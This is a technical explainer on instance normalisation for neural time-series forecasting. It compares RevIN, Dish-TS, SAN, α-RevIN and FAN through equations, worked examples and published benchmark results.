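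The two windows look identical after normalisation, but in the original units a window ending at 130 always leads to 135. Berthelier and colleagues use a saturating signal of this kind to show that instance normalisation can remove the information a forecast needs.

If both windows are equally common and the loss weights them equally, the backbone does best by returning the averages, 2.01 and 2.46. The forecasts are then 137.5 and 142.5 for the upper window, above a ceiling the series never crosses, and 87.5 and 92.5 for the lower one. The MSE is 31.25 for both windows. More training data would not reduce it, but a model with standard normalisation could in principle learn both answers exactly.

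The effect can appear during drift even when the rule behind the series stays constant. Suppose the training period contains only low windows, and the level later rises towards the ceiling. A backbone with RevIN will forecast 140 and 150 where the true values are 135 and 135, an MSE of 125. Standard normalisation might not do better here, because its backbone would also have no training examples near the ceiling. It has the advantage only if the training data include windows at both levels.

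One might give μ and σ back to the backbone as extra inputs. The Non-stationary Transformer (2022) does something similar by feeding the statistics into its attention layers, which weigh inputs against each other. Its designers introduced the term over-stationarisation for the loss of useful information through normalisation. Their remedy depends on the attention layers, and Berthelier and colleagues know of no lightweight, general way to return the statistics to any backbone. Any method that makes the backbone depend on the level again also exposes it to levels absent from its training data.

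### Which components help

Berthelier and colleagues tested RevIN's parts separately. They trained PatchTST on Electricity, Solar (solar power plant output), Traffic and a synthetic dataset, using 168 or 504 past values to forecast the next 24, 168 or 504. Every variant had the same architecture and training settings, with 1,200 epochs and a learning rate of 0.00001. They report the mean over five random seeds, except on Traffic at the two longer horizons, where they ran only one.

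The variants differ in their normalisation (none, standard or RevIN), in whether RevIN includes the affine layer, and in where the training loss is computed. The loss compares either the denormalised forecast with the true values, or the forecast before denormalisation with the normalised horizon (y − μ) / σ. The test MSE is always in the data's own units, so only comparisons between variants at the same setting are meaningful.

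These are the MSEs on Solar for the same sensors at later dates, with the number of past values and the horizon at the head of each column:

| Variant | 168 → 24 | 504 → 24 | 504 → 504 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 3.05 | 3.12 | 2.82 |
| Standard normalisation | 2.30 | 2.16 | 3.55 |
| RevIN without affine layer, loss in data units | 1.47 | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| RevIN without affine layer, normalised loss | 1.46 | 1.38 | 2.33 |
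| Full RevIN, loss in data units | 1.47 | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Full RevIN, normalised loss | 1.47 | 1.38 | 2.33 |

Normalising by window accounts for nearly all of the gain. RevIN's error is about a third lower than that of standard normalisation at each setting. On sensors absent from the training data, the error is about 40 per cent lower, which makes sense because solar plants differ in size and a single mean and standard deviation cannot fit them all.

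The affine layer makes no visible difference. Averaged over all four datasets, RevIN reduced the error by 70.10 per cent without it and 70.11 per cent with it. Both figures are flattering because the baseline has no normalisation, and PatchTST failed to converge without normalisation in the example that Berthelier and colleagues show.

Computing the loss in normalised space reduced the error by 1 to 5 per cent on Solar and by far more on Electricity, where it halved the error at one setting. On Traffic, every version of RevIN was worse than standard normalisation. The Solar gains are small and the tables give no spread across seeds, but without the affine layer, the normalised loss lowered the Solar error at all four settings. With DLinear, it lowered the Solar error at both 24-step settings, made no difference at 504 → 168 and raised the error slightly, from 3.09 to 3.12, at 504 → 504.

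It may seem odd that a model trained on one error should do better when judged on another. For a single window the two are related by

Σ (y − ŷ)² = σ² Σ (ỹ_true − ỹ)²

where ỹ_true is the normalised horizon. A loss in the original units therefore gives each window a weight of σ². A window with a standard deviation of 10 counts a hundred times as much as one with a standard deviation of 1, and large plants or large electricity clients dominate the training. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that equal weights produce a model that generalises better. Statistical theory offers some support. When the unpredictable part of a series grows in proportion to its spread, and one set of parameters fits all windows, weighted least squares prescribes dividing each error by that spread, even if the final score is in the original units.

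Results on Solar also depend on the backbone. *CycleNet* (2024), whose model is built around repeating cycles, reports that RevIN clearly improved its forecasts on ETTh2 and Weather but made them worse on Solar. It attributes this to long runs of zeros at night, which distort the mean. In a window shorter than a day, the share of zeros depends on the hour at which the window ends, so μ and σ vary with the time of day as well as the weather. Berthelier and colleagues removed constant windows and used windows of at least 168 values. Either choice may have reduced the problem, but no experiment in either paper separates these effects from the difference in backbone.

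### Why the affine layer cannot learn a fixed offset

According to Berthelier and colleagues, Kim and colleagues assumed that, because the lookback window and the horizon are close in time, their statistics differ by a fixed shift and a fixed ratio. If so, one could hope that the affine layer's α and β would learn this difference and leave the backbone with inputs and outputs of the same mean and spread.

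In normalised units the difference is

δ = (μ_y − μ_x) / σ_x

λ = σ_y / σ_x

where the subscripts refer to the horizon and the lookback window. In the rising example, the horizon 140, 150 has a mean of 145 and a standard deviation of 5, so δ = 2.68 and λ = 0.45. Both values are the same for every straight rising line of that length, which makes it an ideal case for the assumption.

Even here, the affine layer cannot supply the shift δ. It gives the backbone an input with mean β and standard deviation α, then subtracts the same β from the backbone's output and divides by the same α. For the result to have mean δ, the backbone's output must have mean β + αδ, so the backbone itself has to raise the mean by αδ, whatever β is. With α = 1 and β = 5, for example, the input has mean 5 and the output must have mean 7.68. A smaller α reduces this difference but shrinks the input's spread by the same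 factor, so the difference is always δ input standard deviations.

The remedy that Berthelier and colleagues propose is a second pair of coefficients, α′ and β′, which acts only on the output:

ŷ = σ (α′ · (z − β) / α + β′) + μ

They use a separate α′ and β′ for each group of similar series and start them at the group's average λ and δ in the training data. On their synthetic series, sine waves with rising or falling linear trends, this lowered the normalised error by 10 to 19 per cent compared with plain instance normalisation. Without those starting values, the reduction was only 0.3 per cent.

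The method does not work on the real datasets. The measured δ differs between users and drifts over time for each user, so there is no constant for the extra coefficients to learn. This probably also explains why the original affine layer has so little effect. For example, an electricity client's consumption on Monday evening differs from its average over the past week by an amount that depends on the weather, the season and the hour, so no single number per channel can capture it.

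### Choices in practice

The evidence favours leaving out the affine layer. Li and colleagues tested four backbones on four datasets with and without it, and the average MSE changed by between −0.001 and +0.004, with the increases on ETTh1 and Exchange. Toner and Darlow prove that the layer does not change the set of forecasts a linear backbone can produce, because the model's own bias can already produce anything that α and β add. *CycleNet* omits the layer, and so does *How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* (2024), on the grounds that recent studies found comparable accuracy with fewer parameters.

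Computing the loss in normalised space is a sensible default when the series differ widely in scale, as they do across electricity clients. However, a few almost flat windows can then dominate the training. If a window has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the series then moves by 1, the normalised target is 100 and its square is 10,000. When Berthelier and colleagues scored the forecasts from standard normalisation on Electricity in normalised space, the errors ran to hundreds of billions, presumably because of some nearly constant windows. It is best to filter these windows out before training and to choose between the two losses by the validation error in the original units.

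The value and placement of the small constant ε vary between sources, and both affect the smallest possible divisor. The published code listing adds 0.00001 under the square root, as does Unit8's *layer norm variants*, part of the Darts forecasting library. The documentation of Nixtla's NeuralForecast library gives a default of 0.000001. Toner and Darlow's definition instead adds ε to the standard deviation. With ε = 0.00001, the smallest possible divisor is 0.0032 when ε is under the square root, more than 300 times the 0.00001 that results from adding it to the standard deviation.

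The effect depends on the units. On standardised data, 0.0032 is negligible for most windows. On raw road occupancies, a quiet window may have a standard deviation of 0.003, which makes the divisor 0.0044. The normalised window then has a standard deviation of 0.69 instead of 1, and the equivariance proved above no longer holds exactly. Standardising the data first avoids this. Apart from this, standardising does not change the normalised input, because RevIN cancels it, but it does change each channel's weight in a loss computed on the denormalised forecast.

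A constant window is a harder case. After a night of zeros at a solar plant, μ is 0 and σ is 0.0032. To forecast a morning reading of 5, the backbone would have to output about 1,580. In practice the final forecast will be close to zero. Researchers can drop such windows from a benchmark, but a model in daily use must still produce a forecast at dawn. A lookback window of several days solves the problem for solar data, and for other series one could set a lower limit on σ, such as a fixed fraction of the channel's standard deviation in the training data. Extreme readings inflate σ instead, and Fu and Yang (2025) found that RevIN's MSE rose by 683 per cent on data with severe outliers.

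The mean and standard deviation should be computed separately for each channel. The official code, *RevIN (ICLR 2022)*, does this for every window, so the equivariance holds channel by channel, with a different a and b for each. If all channels shared one mean and standard deviation, a jump in a single road sensor would shift the normalised values of every other sensor. The drawback of separate statistics is that they remove differences in size between channels, so a road at 5 per cent occupancy and one at 50 per cent look alike to a backbone that combines channels.

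The official code also requires the forecast to have the same channels as the input, because each channel needs its own μ and σ to return to its original units. A model that forecasts one target from several other series must therefore take the statistics for denormalisation from the target's own past. The order of operations also matters if the model adds a separate component, such as a calendar effect, to the backbone's output. *How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* adds all the components before denormalising the forecast. The calendar effect then scales with the spread of the recent window, which suits a series whose daily peaks rise with its overall variability but not one whose peaks have a fixed height.

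## Applying Dish-TS when the horizon differs from the input

RevIN denormalises a forecast with the mean and standard deviation of the lookback window, so the backbone has to predict any difference in level between the window and the horizon. Dish-TS estimates the horizon's level with a small separate network and denormalises the forecast with that estimate instead of the window mean.

### Window statistics and sampling frequency

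Fan and colleagues first object to using the mean and standard deviation. They calculate both for one weather series at ten-minute, hourly and daily frequency, get different values each time, and conclude that such statistics don't reliably describe the underlying distribution.

A series' statistics do depend on the frequency at which it is recorded. If a temperature follows a sine wave between 5 and 25 degrees every day, its hourly readings have a standard deviation of about 7.1 degrees, while the standard deviation of its daily averages is zero. But a forecaster's input and output share one frequency, so RevIN only has to apply the same rule to every window. The proof that RevIN cancels a shift or a rescaling does not rely on a true distribution. A learned coefficient comes from the same L readings as the mean, so it cannot recover what happened between them.

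A learned coefficient can weight the readings unequally. After a jump, the mean of the last 96 values takes 96 steps to reach the new level. A coefficient that averaged only the last 24 would get there in 24 steps, but with about four times the estimation noise. Unequal weighting seems a better reason to learn the coefficients than the argument about sampling.

### The offset between window and horizon

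Fan and colleagues also argue that RevIN assumes the lookback window and the horizon share the same statistics. This is wrong as a claim about what RevIN can forecast, because the backbone can return values with a nonzero mean, as in the rising-window example.

The Dish-TS appendix contains a more defensible version of the argument. It plots the mean and standard deviation of 100 lookback windows and 100 horizons from ETTm2, a 15-minute record from an electricity transformer, and observes that a backbone has to cover the whole distance between the two groups under RevIN but a shorter distance under Dish-TS. *Inner-Instance Normalization for Time Series Forecasting* (Jibao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the change in statistics as something the backbone must handle. The argument for Dish-TS is therefore that one component can forecast the level while the backbone forecasts the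 rest.

The division has some appeal because the offset is not constant, as Berthelier and colleagues found, and Dish-TS computes new coefficients for every window.

### The coefficient networks

Fan and colleagues call a network that turns a window into a level and a scale a Conet, short for coefficient net. Dish-TS has two of them. BackConet describes the lookback window and HoriConet estimates the horizon, but both receive the lookback window as input. In the version that Fan and colleagues test, each is a single layer. For one channel, the level coefficients are

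φ_b = g( Σ vᵢ xᵢ )

φ_h = g( Σ wᵢ xᵢ )

where v and w are learned weights, one per past value, and g is a leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small slope. The scaling coefficients need no further parameters:

ξ_b = √( (1/L) Σ (xᵢ − φ_b)² )

ξ_h = √( (1/L) Σ (xᵢ − φ_h)² )

The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Normalise the window: x̃ = (x − φ_b) / ξ_b
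2. Run the backbone: z = f(x̃)
3. Denormalise: ŷ = ξ_h·z + φ_h

If φ_b and φ_h both equal the window mean, this is RevIN without its affine layer.

Dish-TS has 2LN weights for N channels and L past values. With 21 weather variables and 336 past values, that is 14,112 parameters, compared with 42 for RevIN. The extra memory is still negligible. Fan and colleagues measured at most 4 MiB, on top of about 2,500 MiB for one backbone and up to 9,100 MiB for another.

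### The extra loss term

The forecast error alone does not determine φ_h. If HoriConet's level is 10 too high, the backbone can learn to output values that bring the forecast down by 10, and the loss is the same. Fan and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

loss = Σ (ŷ − y)² + α (ȳ − φ_h)²

Here ȳ is the true mean of the horizon, which is known during training, and α sets the weight of the penalty. In tests with α from 0 to 1, its value made little difference below about 168 steps, but for longer windows and horizons the error rose quickly without the penalty (α = 0). Berthelier and colleagues also note that learning the output coefficients takes careful regularisation.

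The penalty turns HoriConet into a linear forecaster of the horizon's mean. Dish-TS can therefore help only as far as a weighted sum of past values can predict that mean.

Fan and colleagues tried three ways to initialise the weights: all equal, drawn from a normal distribution, or drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They describe the results as similar in most cases, but uniform weights were best in 9 of 12 comparisons, sometimes by a large margin. With the Autoformer backbone on Weather, equal weights gave nearly twice the error of uniform weights at 24 steps (1.579 against 0.799), and normal weights gave 70 per cent more error than uniform weights at 168 steps.

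### What access to the raw level gains and loses

HoriConet takes the window in its original units, whereas a backbone under RevIN receives only normalised values. This matters for the series with a ceiling at 135, because RevIN gives the backbone the same input for the window 100, 110, 120, 130 as for 50, 60, 70, 80.

With a weight of −1.033 on the first value of the window, 1.833 on the last and zero on the others, φ_h is 135 for the upper window and 95 for the lower one, which are the correct horizon means. The average MSE can then fall from 31.25 to about 4.2, even if the backbone receives the same input for both windows.

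Dish-TS loses RevIN's guarantee against shifts. These weights sum to 0.8, so if the whole series and its ceiling rise by 100, φ_h rises by only 80 and the forecast level is 20 too low. The frozen line 40 + 0.6x makes the same kind of error.

Adding b to every value in the window changes a level coefficient by b times the sum of its weights, as long as that coefficient stays positive. Dish-TS responds correctly to every shift only if both sets of weights sum to 1, which training does not enforce. Multiplying the window by a positive number causes no such problem, because it multiplies both levels and both scales by the same number.

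### A predicted change of level also enlarges the scale

The formula for ξ_h has a side effect. Let μ and s be the mean and standard deviation of the lookback window, and write each deviation as

xᵢ − φ_h = (xᵢ − μ) + (μ − φ_h)

After squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. What remains is

ξ_h² = s² + (μ − φ_h)²

The window 100, 110, 120, 130 has a mean of 115, a variance of 125 and a standard deviation of 11.18. If HoriConet correctly forecasts a mean of 145 for the horizon 140, 150, then ξ_h² = 125 + (145 − 115)² = 1,025 and ξ_h = 32.0, while the horizon's true standard deviation is only 5.

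Dish-TS has corrected the offset but made the scale worse. The backbone's targets are now −0.16 and 0.16, so it no longer needs to shift its output, but it has to shrink it much more than under RevIN. An error of 0.1 in the backbone's output also becomes 3.2 in the original units, compared with 1.1 under RevIN, which makes the squared error 8.2 times as large.

The effect is most harmful when the level of a low-variance series changes. Suppose the window has a standard deviation of 1 and HoriConet forecasts that the level will rise by 20. Then ξ_h is 20.02, and a backbone error of 0.1 becomes an error of 2, twice the window's standard deviation. The same problem occurs with a smooth trend over a long horizon, because the offset grows with the horizon and the fluctuations do not.

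ξ_h also cannot fall below s, so Dish-TS cannot allow for a calmer period ahead. A forecast fall in level increases ξ_h as much as a rise of the same size, although counts usually fluctuate less at a lower level. If φ_h is wrong because the series has moved outside its training range, the error inflates ξ_h as well.

The enlargement is harmless when the level hardly changes, and it can help when larger swings accompany a rise, as in the early weeks of an epidemic. Jibao and colleagues avoid the coupling in their method by computing the scale from the window after subtracting its mean, so the scale does not depend on the forecast level.

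### The published gains on ETT and Weather

Fan and colleagues added Dish-TS to three backbones: Informer, Autoformer (a transformer that compares a series with delayed copies of itself) and N-BEATS (a stack of fully connected layers). They used five datasets, including ETTh1, ETTm2 and Weather. The lookback window and the horizon always had the same length, which ranged from 24 to 336 steps on all but the influenza data. Each result is an average of three runs. Dish-TS reduced the error by an average of 28.6 per cent when forecasting single series and 21.9 per cent when forecasting all channels together.

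These are some of the MSEs for all channels together. Fan and colleagues divided the ETT values by 10 and the Weather values by 1,000 for display.

| Dataset and length | Informer | Informer + Dish-TS | Autoformer | Autoformer + Dish-TS | N-BEATS | N-BEATS + Dish-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 24 | 0.988 | 0.876 | 1.451 | 1.019 | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| ETTh1, 336 | 2.825 | 1.779 | 1.334 | 1.147 | 1.128 | 1.055 |
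| ETTm2, 24 | 1.352 | 0.608 | 0.834 | 0.676 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| ETTm2, 336 | 2.778 | 1.620 | 1.795 | 1.603 | 1.498 | 1.448 |
| Weather, 24 | 3.552 | 2.224 | 4.485 | 2.481 | 2.557 | 2.267 |
| Weather, 336 | 3.472 | 2.238 | 3.910 | 3.314 | 2.043 | 1.757 |

The gain from Dish-TS depends heavily on the backbone. Over the ten ETT settings, it averaged about 44 per cent for Informer, 17 per cent for Autoformer and 4 per cent for N-BEATS, which was the most accurate of the three without Dish-TS. On single Weather series at 24 steps, Dish-TS cut error by 80 per cent for Informer and by less than 1 per cent for N-BEATS.

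In forecasts of single ETTh1 series 48 steps ahead, Dish-TS improved N-BEATS by about 5 per cent with lookback windows of 48 to 144 values and by 17 per cent with 240, mostly because the error of N-BEATS without Dish-TS rose at that length. With a lookback window of 96 values and horizons of 336 to 720 steps, the improvement ranged from 3 to 17 per cent.

### Weak baselines on unscaled data

Fan and colleagues trained and tested every model on unscaled data so that the errors would reflect the shift directly. This unusual choice makes the comparison hard to interpret. They report that Informer and Autoformer hardly converged on the raw Electricity data, and any method that divides the input by something close to its spread would have helped both models.

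The missing control is the same backbone with standard normalisation, its forecasts converted back to the original units before scoring. Berthelier and colleagues found that standard normalisation reduced PatchTST's 24-step error on Solar by 14 to 20 per cent compared with no normalisation, on sensors absent from the training data. That reduction is somewhat smaller than the average gain from Dish-TS and comes from different data and a different backbone, but it is large enough for the missing control to matter.

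Raw units also distort the Weather scores. An MSE of 2,224 mostly reflects the few variables with the largest values, because it is averaged over 21 variables as different as humidity and temperature.

The comparison with RevIN is fairer, since both methods rescale the input. Fan and colleagues ran it with Autoformer. For all channels together, Dish-TS had the lower MSE at every length they report:

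| Dataset | Length | No normalisation | RevIN | Dish-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 24 | 1.451 | 1.245 | 1.018 |
| ETTh1 | 168 | 1.267 | 1.462 | 1.148 |
| ETTm2 | 24 | 0.834 | 0.794 | 0.651 |
| ETTm2 | 168 | 1.404 | 1.501 | 1.325 |
| Weather | 24 | 4.485 | 3.523 | 2.481 |
| Weather | 168 | 4.053 | 3.658 | 3.283 |

Dish-TS beats RevIN by 10 to 30 per cent in these rows. But at 168 steps on both ETT datasets, RevIN did worse than no normalisation, whereas most later work finds the opposite on such data. Either RevIN works badly with Autoformer in this set-up or the model was trained poorly, and either way the comparison overstates the advantage of Dish-TS.

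### Reruns on scaled data

Later papers that first standardise the data report much poorer results for Dish-TS. Zhao and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because they found it unstable when forecasting a single target series.

The most extensive rerun comes from Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *NoRIN*. They tested six backbones on Exchange and four ETT datasets at horizons of 96, 336 and 720 steps, with three random seeds each. The size of their errors matches the usual standardised benchmarks. These are MSEs on ETTh2 at 336 steps, with the standard deviation across seeds:

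| Backbone | No normalisation | RevIN | Dish-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | 2.588 ± 0.459 | 0.460 ± 0.002 | 3.563 ± 1.980 |
| PatchTST | 0.528 ± 0.032 | 0.429 ± 0.000 | 5.459 ± 6.962 |
| iTransformer | 1.307 ± 0.028 | 0.447 ± 0.002 | 5.021 ± 4.113 |
| TimesNet | 2.147 ± 0.118 | 0.481 ± 0.006 | 2.671 ± 0.665 |
| DLinear | 0.571 ± 0.001 | 0.421 ± 0.000 | 0.546 ± 0.024 |

For PatchTST, the standard deviation of the MSE over three seeds exceeds the mean. Since an MSE cannot be negative, one of the three runs must have been far worse than the other two. Dish-TS seems to fail badly on occasional runs, so the mean is a poor guide to a typical run.

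DLinear is the exception, as its error with Dish-TS was within 5 per cent of its error with no normalisation in all 15 settings. This is probably because, with a linear backbone and linear level coefficients, the forecast is close to an unrestricted linear function of the window, which DLinear already computes without normalisation. RevIN helps on ETTh2 because it forces the weights to sum to 1. At 720 steps, DLinear's error there was 0.453 with RevIN and 0.819 with Dish-TS.

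Zhang and Xiao attribute the failures to poorly behaved second-order statistics under their training budget. Some caution is warranted because they were promoting a rival method and tuned it with 60 trials per configuration. A poorly chosen α or learning rate could explain some of the failures.

But a separate rerun points the same way. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeAPN*, added both methods to FEDformer, a transformer that works partly on the frequencies in a series. Averaged over four horizons from 96 to 720 steps, the MSEs were:

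| Dataset | FEDformer alone | With RevIN | With Dish-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 0.439 | 0.479 | 1.005 |
| ETTm2 | 0.303 | 0.310 | 0.759 |
| Weather | 0.365 | 0.268 | 0.398 |

On ETTh1 and ETTm1, Dish-TS came within 2 per cent of RevIN. Hu and colleagues also tried Dish-TS with DLinear, found that it consistently made the forecasts worse, and left those results out of their table.

ETTh2 and ETTm2 were recorded at the same place, hourly and every 15 minutes respectively. In Zhang and Xiao's runs, these two and Exchange are also the datasets where RevIN helps Informer and iTransformer most, which suggests that their level shifts a good deal. Dish-TS therefore tends to fail on the series that most need a correction for drift.

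Adding Dish-TS to a model that already has RevIN does little to reduce forecast error. In *Online time series prediction using feature adjustment* (2025), adding it to an iTransformer with RevIN raised the MSE on ETTh1 from 0.276 to 0.293 and lowered it on Weather from 0.155 to 0.152.

### Why scaling the data first may hurt

Two features of the level coefficients behave differently on raw and standardised data. The reruns do not test either feature separately, so this explanation is an inference from the equations.

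HoriConet computes φ_h as a weighted sum of past values, with no intercept. For the series that fluctuates around 100 with a standard deviation of 12.5, φ_h can only come out near 100 if the weights sum to nearly 1. If the mean later rises to 150, φ_h therefore rises to about 150 too. After standard normalisation the training mean is 0, and weights that sum to nearly 0 forecast it just as well. The same rise is now four standard deviations, but φ_h can stay near 0 while ξ_h grows from 1 to √(1 + 16) = 4.1. HoriConet has then stored the old mean, which instance normalisation was supposed to prevent.

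The leaky ReLU adds a second problem, because about half of standardised values are negative. Suppose its slope for negative numbers is 0.01, a common choice, and BackConet's weights average the window. A window with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2 gives φ_b = 2 and ξ_b = 0.2, and the backbone receives the full shape centred on zero. The same shape with mean −2 gives φ_b = −0.02 and ξ_b = 1.99, so the backbone receives a nearly flat line close to −1. Electricity consumption and patient counts are never negative in their original units, so Fan and colleagues would rarely have met it on those datasets.

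### Using Dish-TS in practice

The evidence favours RevIN as the default. Dish-TS is worth a trial when the level of the horizon clearly depends on the absolute level of the window, as it does near a capacity limit, and the training data cover the levels that will occur in use. The trial needs RevIN on the same backbone as a baseline, and more than three seeds, because one failed run can dominate the average.

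Two checks on the validation data help to diagnose a failure. The first is whether φ_h is closer to the true horizon mean than the window mean is. If it isn't, HoriConet is adding only noise. The second is the ratio of ξ_h to the window's standard deviation, which should stay near 1 unless the series becomes more variable when its level changes.

A simple change to the formula would restore the protection against shifts. One could compute the window's mean μ and standard deviation s as in RevIN, apply HoriConet's weights to the normalised window and drop the leaky ReLU:

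φ_h = μ + s · Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / s

The level forecast then moves with any shift or positive rescaling of the window, whatever the weights are. Using s in place of ξ_h would also stop a forecast rise from inflating the scale. But this version no longer uses the raw level, so it could not distinguish the two windows near the ceiling. It amounts to RevIN with an extra linear path to the horizon's mean.

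## Choosing among later normalisation methods

Each later method changes how much of the level and spread RevIN removes, how it computes these statistics, or the affine map it applies to every value. They are best compared by what goes wrong with RevIN on a given series.

### When the level or spread carries information

The two windows in the ceiling example illustrate over-stationarisation because they look the same after normalisation but have different futures. One can check for this on validation data by expressing a trained RevIN model's errors in normalised units and testing whether they depend on the window's mean or standard deviation. If the forecasts are consistently too high after windows with a high mean, the level contained information that RevIN removed.

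The Non-stationary Transformer returns the removed statistics through its attention layers. These layers score each pair of time steps by multiplying a query vector from one step by a key vector from the other, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights. Let Q and K hold the queries and keys of the raw window, Q′ and K′ those of the normalised window, and d the length of each vector. If queries and keys are linear functions of the input and all channels share one σ, then

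softmax(QKᵀ / √d) = softmax((σ²·Q′K′ᵀ + 1·(Kμ_Q)ᵀ) / √d)

Here μ_Q is the average raw query and 1 is a column of ones. The model can therefore recover the raw window's attention weights from the normalised window by multiplying the scores by σ² and adding one correction per key. The Non-stationary Transformer replaces σ² with a positive number τ and the corrections with a vector Δ. Two small networks compute τ and Δ from the raw window, σ and μ.

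If two past steps have attention scores of 0.2 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 55 and 45 per cent. Multiplying the scores by τ = 9, as for a window with a standard deviation of 3, changes them to 1.8 and 0 and the weights to 86 and 14 per cent. Attention is therefore more selective for a volatile window than for a calm one of the same shape. Denormalisation still uses the window's own mean and standard deviation.

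The Non-stationary Transformer's gain over RevIN is small. In *Adaptive Normalization for Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues compared the two methods on nine datasets with the transformers FEDformer and Autoformer. In all 18 comparisons, the two methods' errors were within 5 per cent of each other. The Non-stationary Transformer had the lower error in nine, RevIN in eight, and one was a tie.

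α-RevIN works with any backbone because it leaves some of the level and spread in the input. Yu, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models*, define it as

x̃ = (x − αμ) / σ^α

ŷ = σ^α·ỹ + αμ

With α = 1, this is RevIN without its affine layer, and with α = 0 it has no effect. Yu et al. use α = 0.99 in their main experiments.

That setting preserves little of the level. The windows 100, 110, 120, 130 and 50, 60, 70, 80 have normalised means of 0.105 and 0.060, while neighbouring values within each window are 0.92 apart. A backbone needs large weights to use this small difference. With α = 0.95, the means differ by 0.25.

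Partial removal also weakens the protection against shifts. If a fraction α of the level is removed and a linear backbone's weights sum to w, a rise of b in the whole series leaves the forecast too low by (1 − α)(1 − w)b. For a rise of 50 and α = 0.99, the forecast is at most 0.5 too low when w lies between 0 and 1, but 4.5 too high if the backbone has learned w = 10 to exploit the level.

Yu and colleagues compared four settings on nine datasets, averaging over four horizons. These are the MSEs on five of them:

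| Dataset | No normalisation | α = 0.95 | α = 0.99 | RevIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 0.480 | 0.423 | 0.373 | 0.377 |
| ETTm2 | 0.308 | 0.357 | 0.285 | 0.286 |
| Weather | 0.271 | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.271 |
| Exchange | 0.298 | 0.246 | 0.315 | 0.355 |
| Solar | 0.227 | 0.223 | 0.229 | 0.256 |

α = 0.99 had a lower MSE than RevIN on all nine datasets, but a higher MAE on four of them. The improvements on the ETT data are too small to trust from one random seed. Exchange and Solar show clearer gains, and there α = 0.95 did better still. On ETTm2, however, α = 0.95 was worse than both RevIN and no normalisation, so α needs tuning on validation data for each dataset.

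### When the statistics change within the window or by the horizon

SAN (slicing adaptive normalisation), the method that Liu and her co-authors propose, divides the window into slices of equal length and normalises each slice by its own mean and standard deviation. A small network then forecasts the mean and standard deviation of every slice in the horizon. For future slice k,

μ̂ₖ = W₁·gₖ + W₂·ρ

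ŷ = σ̂ₖ·ỹ + μ̂ₖ

where ρ is the mean of the whole window and gₖ is the network's output, computed from the window and from its slice means minus ρ. W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, one of each per channel, which start at 1. A second network forecasts σ̂ₖ.

When SAN splits the earlier window 100, 110, 120, 130 into slices of two, the slice means are 105 and 125, both standard deviations are 5, and the backbone receives −1, 1, −1, 1. The normalised target for the horizon 140, 150 is also −1, 1, so the backbone only has to continue a repeating pattern, while the network for the means must forecast the rise. SAN also forecasts the scale separately from the level, which avoids the flaw that gave Dish-TS a scale of 32.0 for the same horizon.

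Its protection against shifts depends on the learned weight W₂. If training has moved W₂ from 1 to 0.9, a rise of 50 in the input level raises the forecast level by only 45.

The networks that predict the statistics train first, with the true mean and standard deviation of each slice of the horizon as targets. Their weights then stay fixed while the backbone trains. This prevents the backbone from compensating for a wrong level forecast. Dish-TS discourages such compensation with a penalty.

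The slice length must also be chosen, and is usually 24 for hourly data. With one-day slices, the backbone does not receive the difference between a busy Friday and a quiet Sunday, so the network for the means has to forecast it. The length must divide both the window and the horizon, so Liu and her co-authors used six-day slices for daily exchange rates, although a week would have been more natural.

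In Liu and colleagues' tests with FEDformer, SAN's MSE was on average about 10 per cent lower than that of the best of RevIN, the Non-stationary Transformer and Dish-TS. The largest reduction was 37 per cent, on the Exchange dataset. On Weather, SAN was 4 to 5 per cent worse than the best of the other three, and Liu and colleagues suggest over-stationarisation as the cause.

That explanation is doubtful, because SAN beat RevIN on Weather with most backbones in later comparisons, including all four tested in *Frequency Adaptive Normalization For Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting*.

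SAN's overall advantage over RevIN also shrinks in reruns. Across the 90 settings that Zhang and Xiao tested, SAN's average MSE was 0.013 lower than RevIN's. More than 90% of that difference comes from one setting, TimesNet on Exchange at 720 steps, where RevIN's results varied widely between runs (2.27 ± 1.93). Without that setting, the two methods are practically equal on average.

*FreqLite* offers a lighter correction for a level that drifts along the horizon. For each forecast step, its adaptive version of RevIN learns a change of scale, a shift and the share of the drift seen in the window to carry forward. A learned gate between 0 and 1 controls how strongly these apply, and at 0 the method is plain RevIN. The scale and shift are the same for every window, so they have the problem that Berthelier and colleagues found with fixed offsets. Only the drift term depends on the current window.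 The largest gain was about 5 per cent, on the influenza data.

The adaptive part of *FreqLite* initially failed to train. The corrections start at zero, so the gate has no gradient at first. If the gate also starts near zero, the corrections get almost no gradient either, and neither learns. Starting with the gate open enough for gradients to flow fixed the problem.

### When the seasonal pattern changes

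A sine wave that slows down can keep the same mean and standard deviation from window to window, so RevIN does not adjust for the change. Ye et al. designed frequency adaptive normalisation (FAN) for such cases. FAN uses the Fourier transform, which represents a window as a sum of waves. In a window of 96 hourly readings, frequency 0 is the mean and a daily cycle is frequency 4, because it repeats four times.

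FAN takes four steps for each channel:

1. Find the K frequencies with the largest amplitudes in the window.
2. Add up those waves to get x_main, and subtract it: x_rest = x − x_main.
3. Forecast the remainder with the backbone, and the main part with a small separate network that receives x_main and x.
4. Add the two forecasts.

A second loss term compares the forecast of the main part with the dominant waves of the true horizon.

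Ye et al. set K for each dataset by counting the frequencies whose amplitude is at least a tenth of the largest, averaged over the training windows. K is 2 for Exchange and 30 for Traffic. Since 96 readings have only 49 frequencies, FAN removes most of them from a Traffic window before the backbone receives it.

FAN's separate network does much of the forecasting. With SCINet on ETTh1 at 96 steps, the MSE was 0.362 for the full method, 0.392 without the backbone, and 0.582 when the window's own waves were reused for the horizon instead of being forecast. Across ETTh1 and Weather, removing the backbone raised the error by 6 to 15 per cent. FAN is therefore close to an extra forecasting model attached to the backbone, which may explain why it helps weak backbones most.

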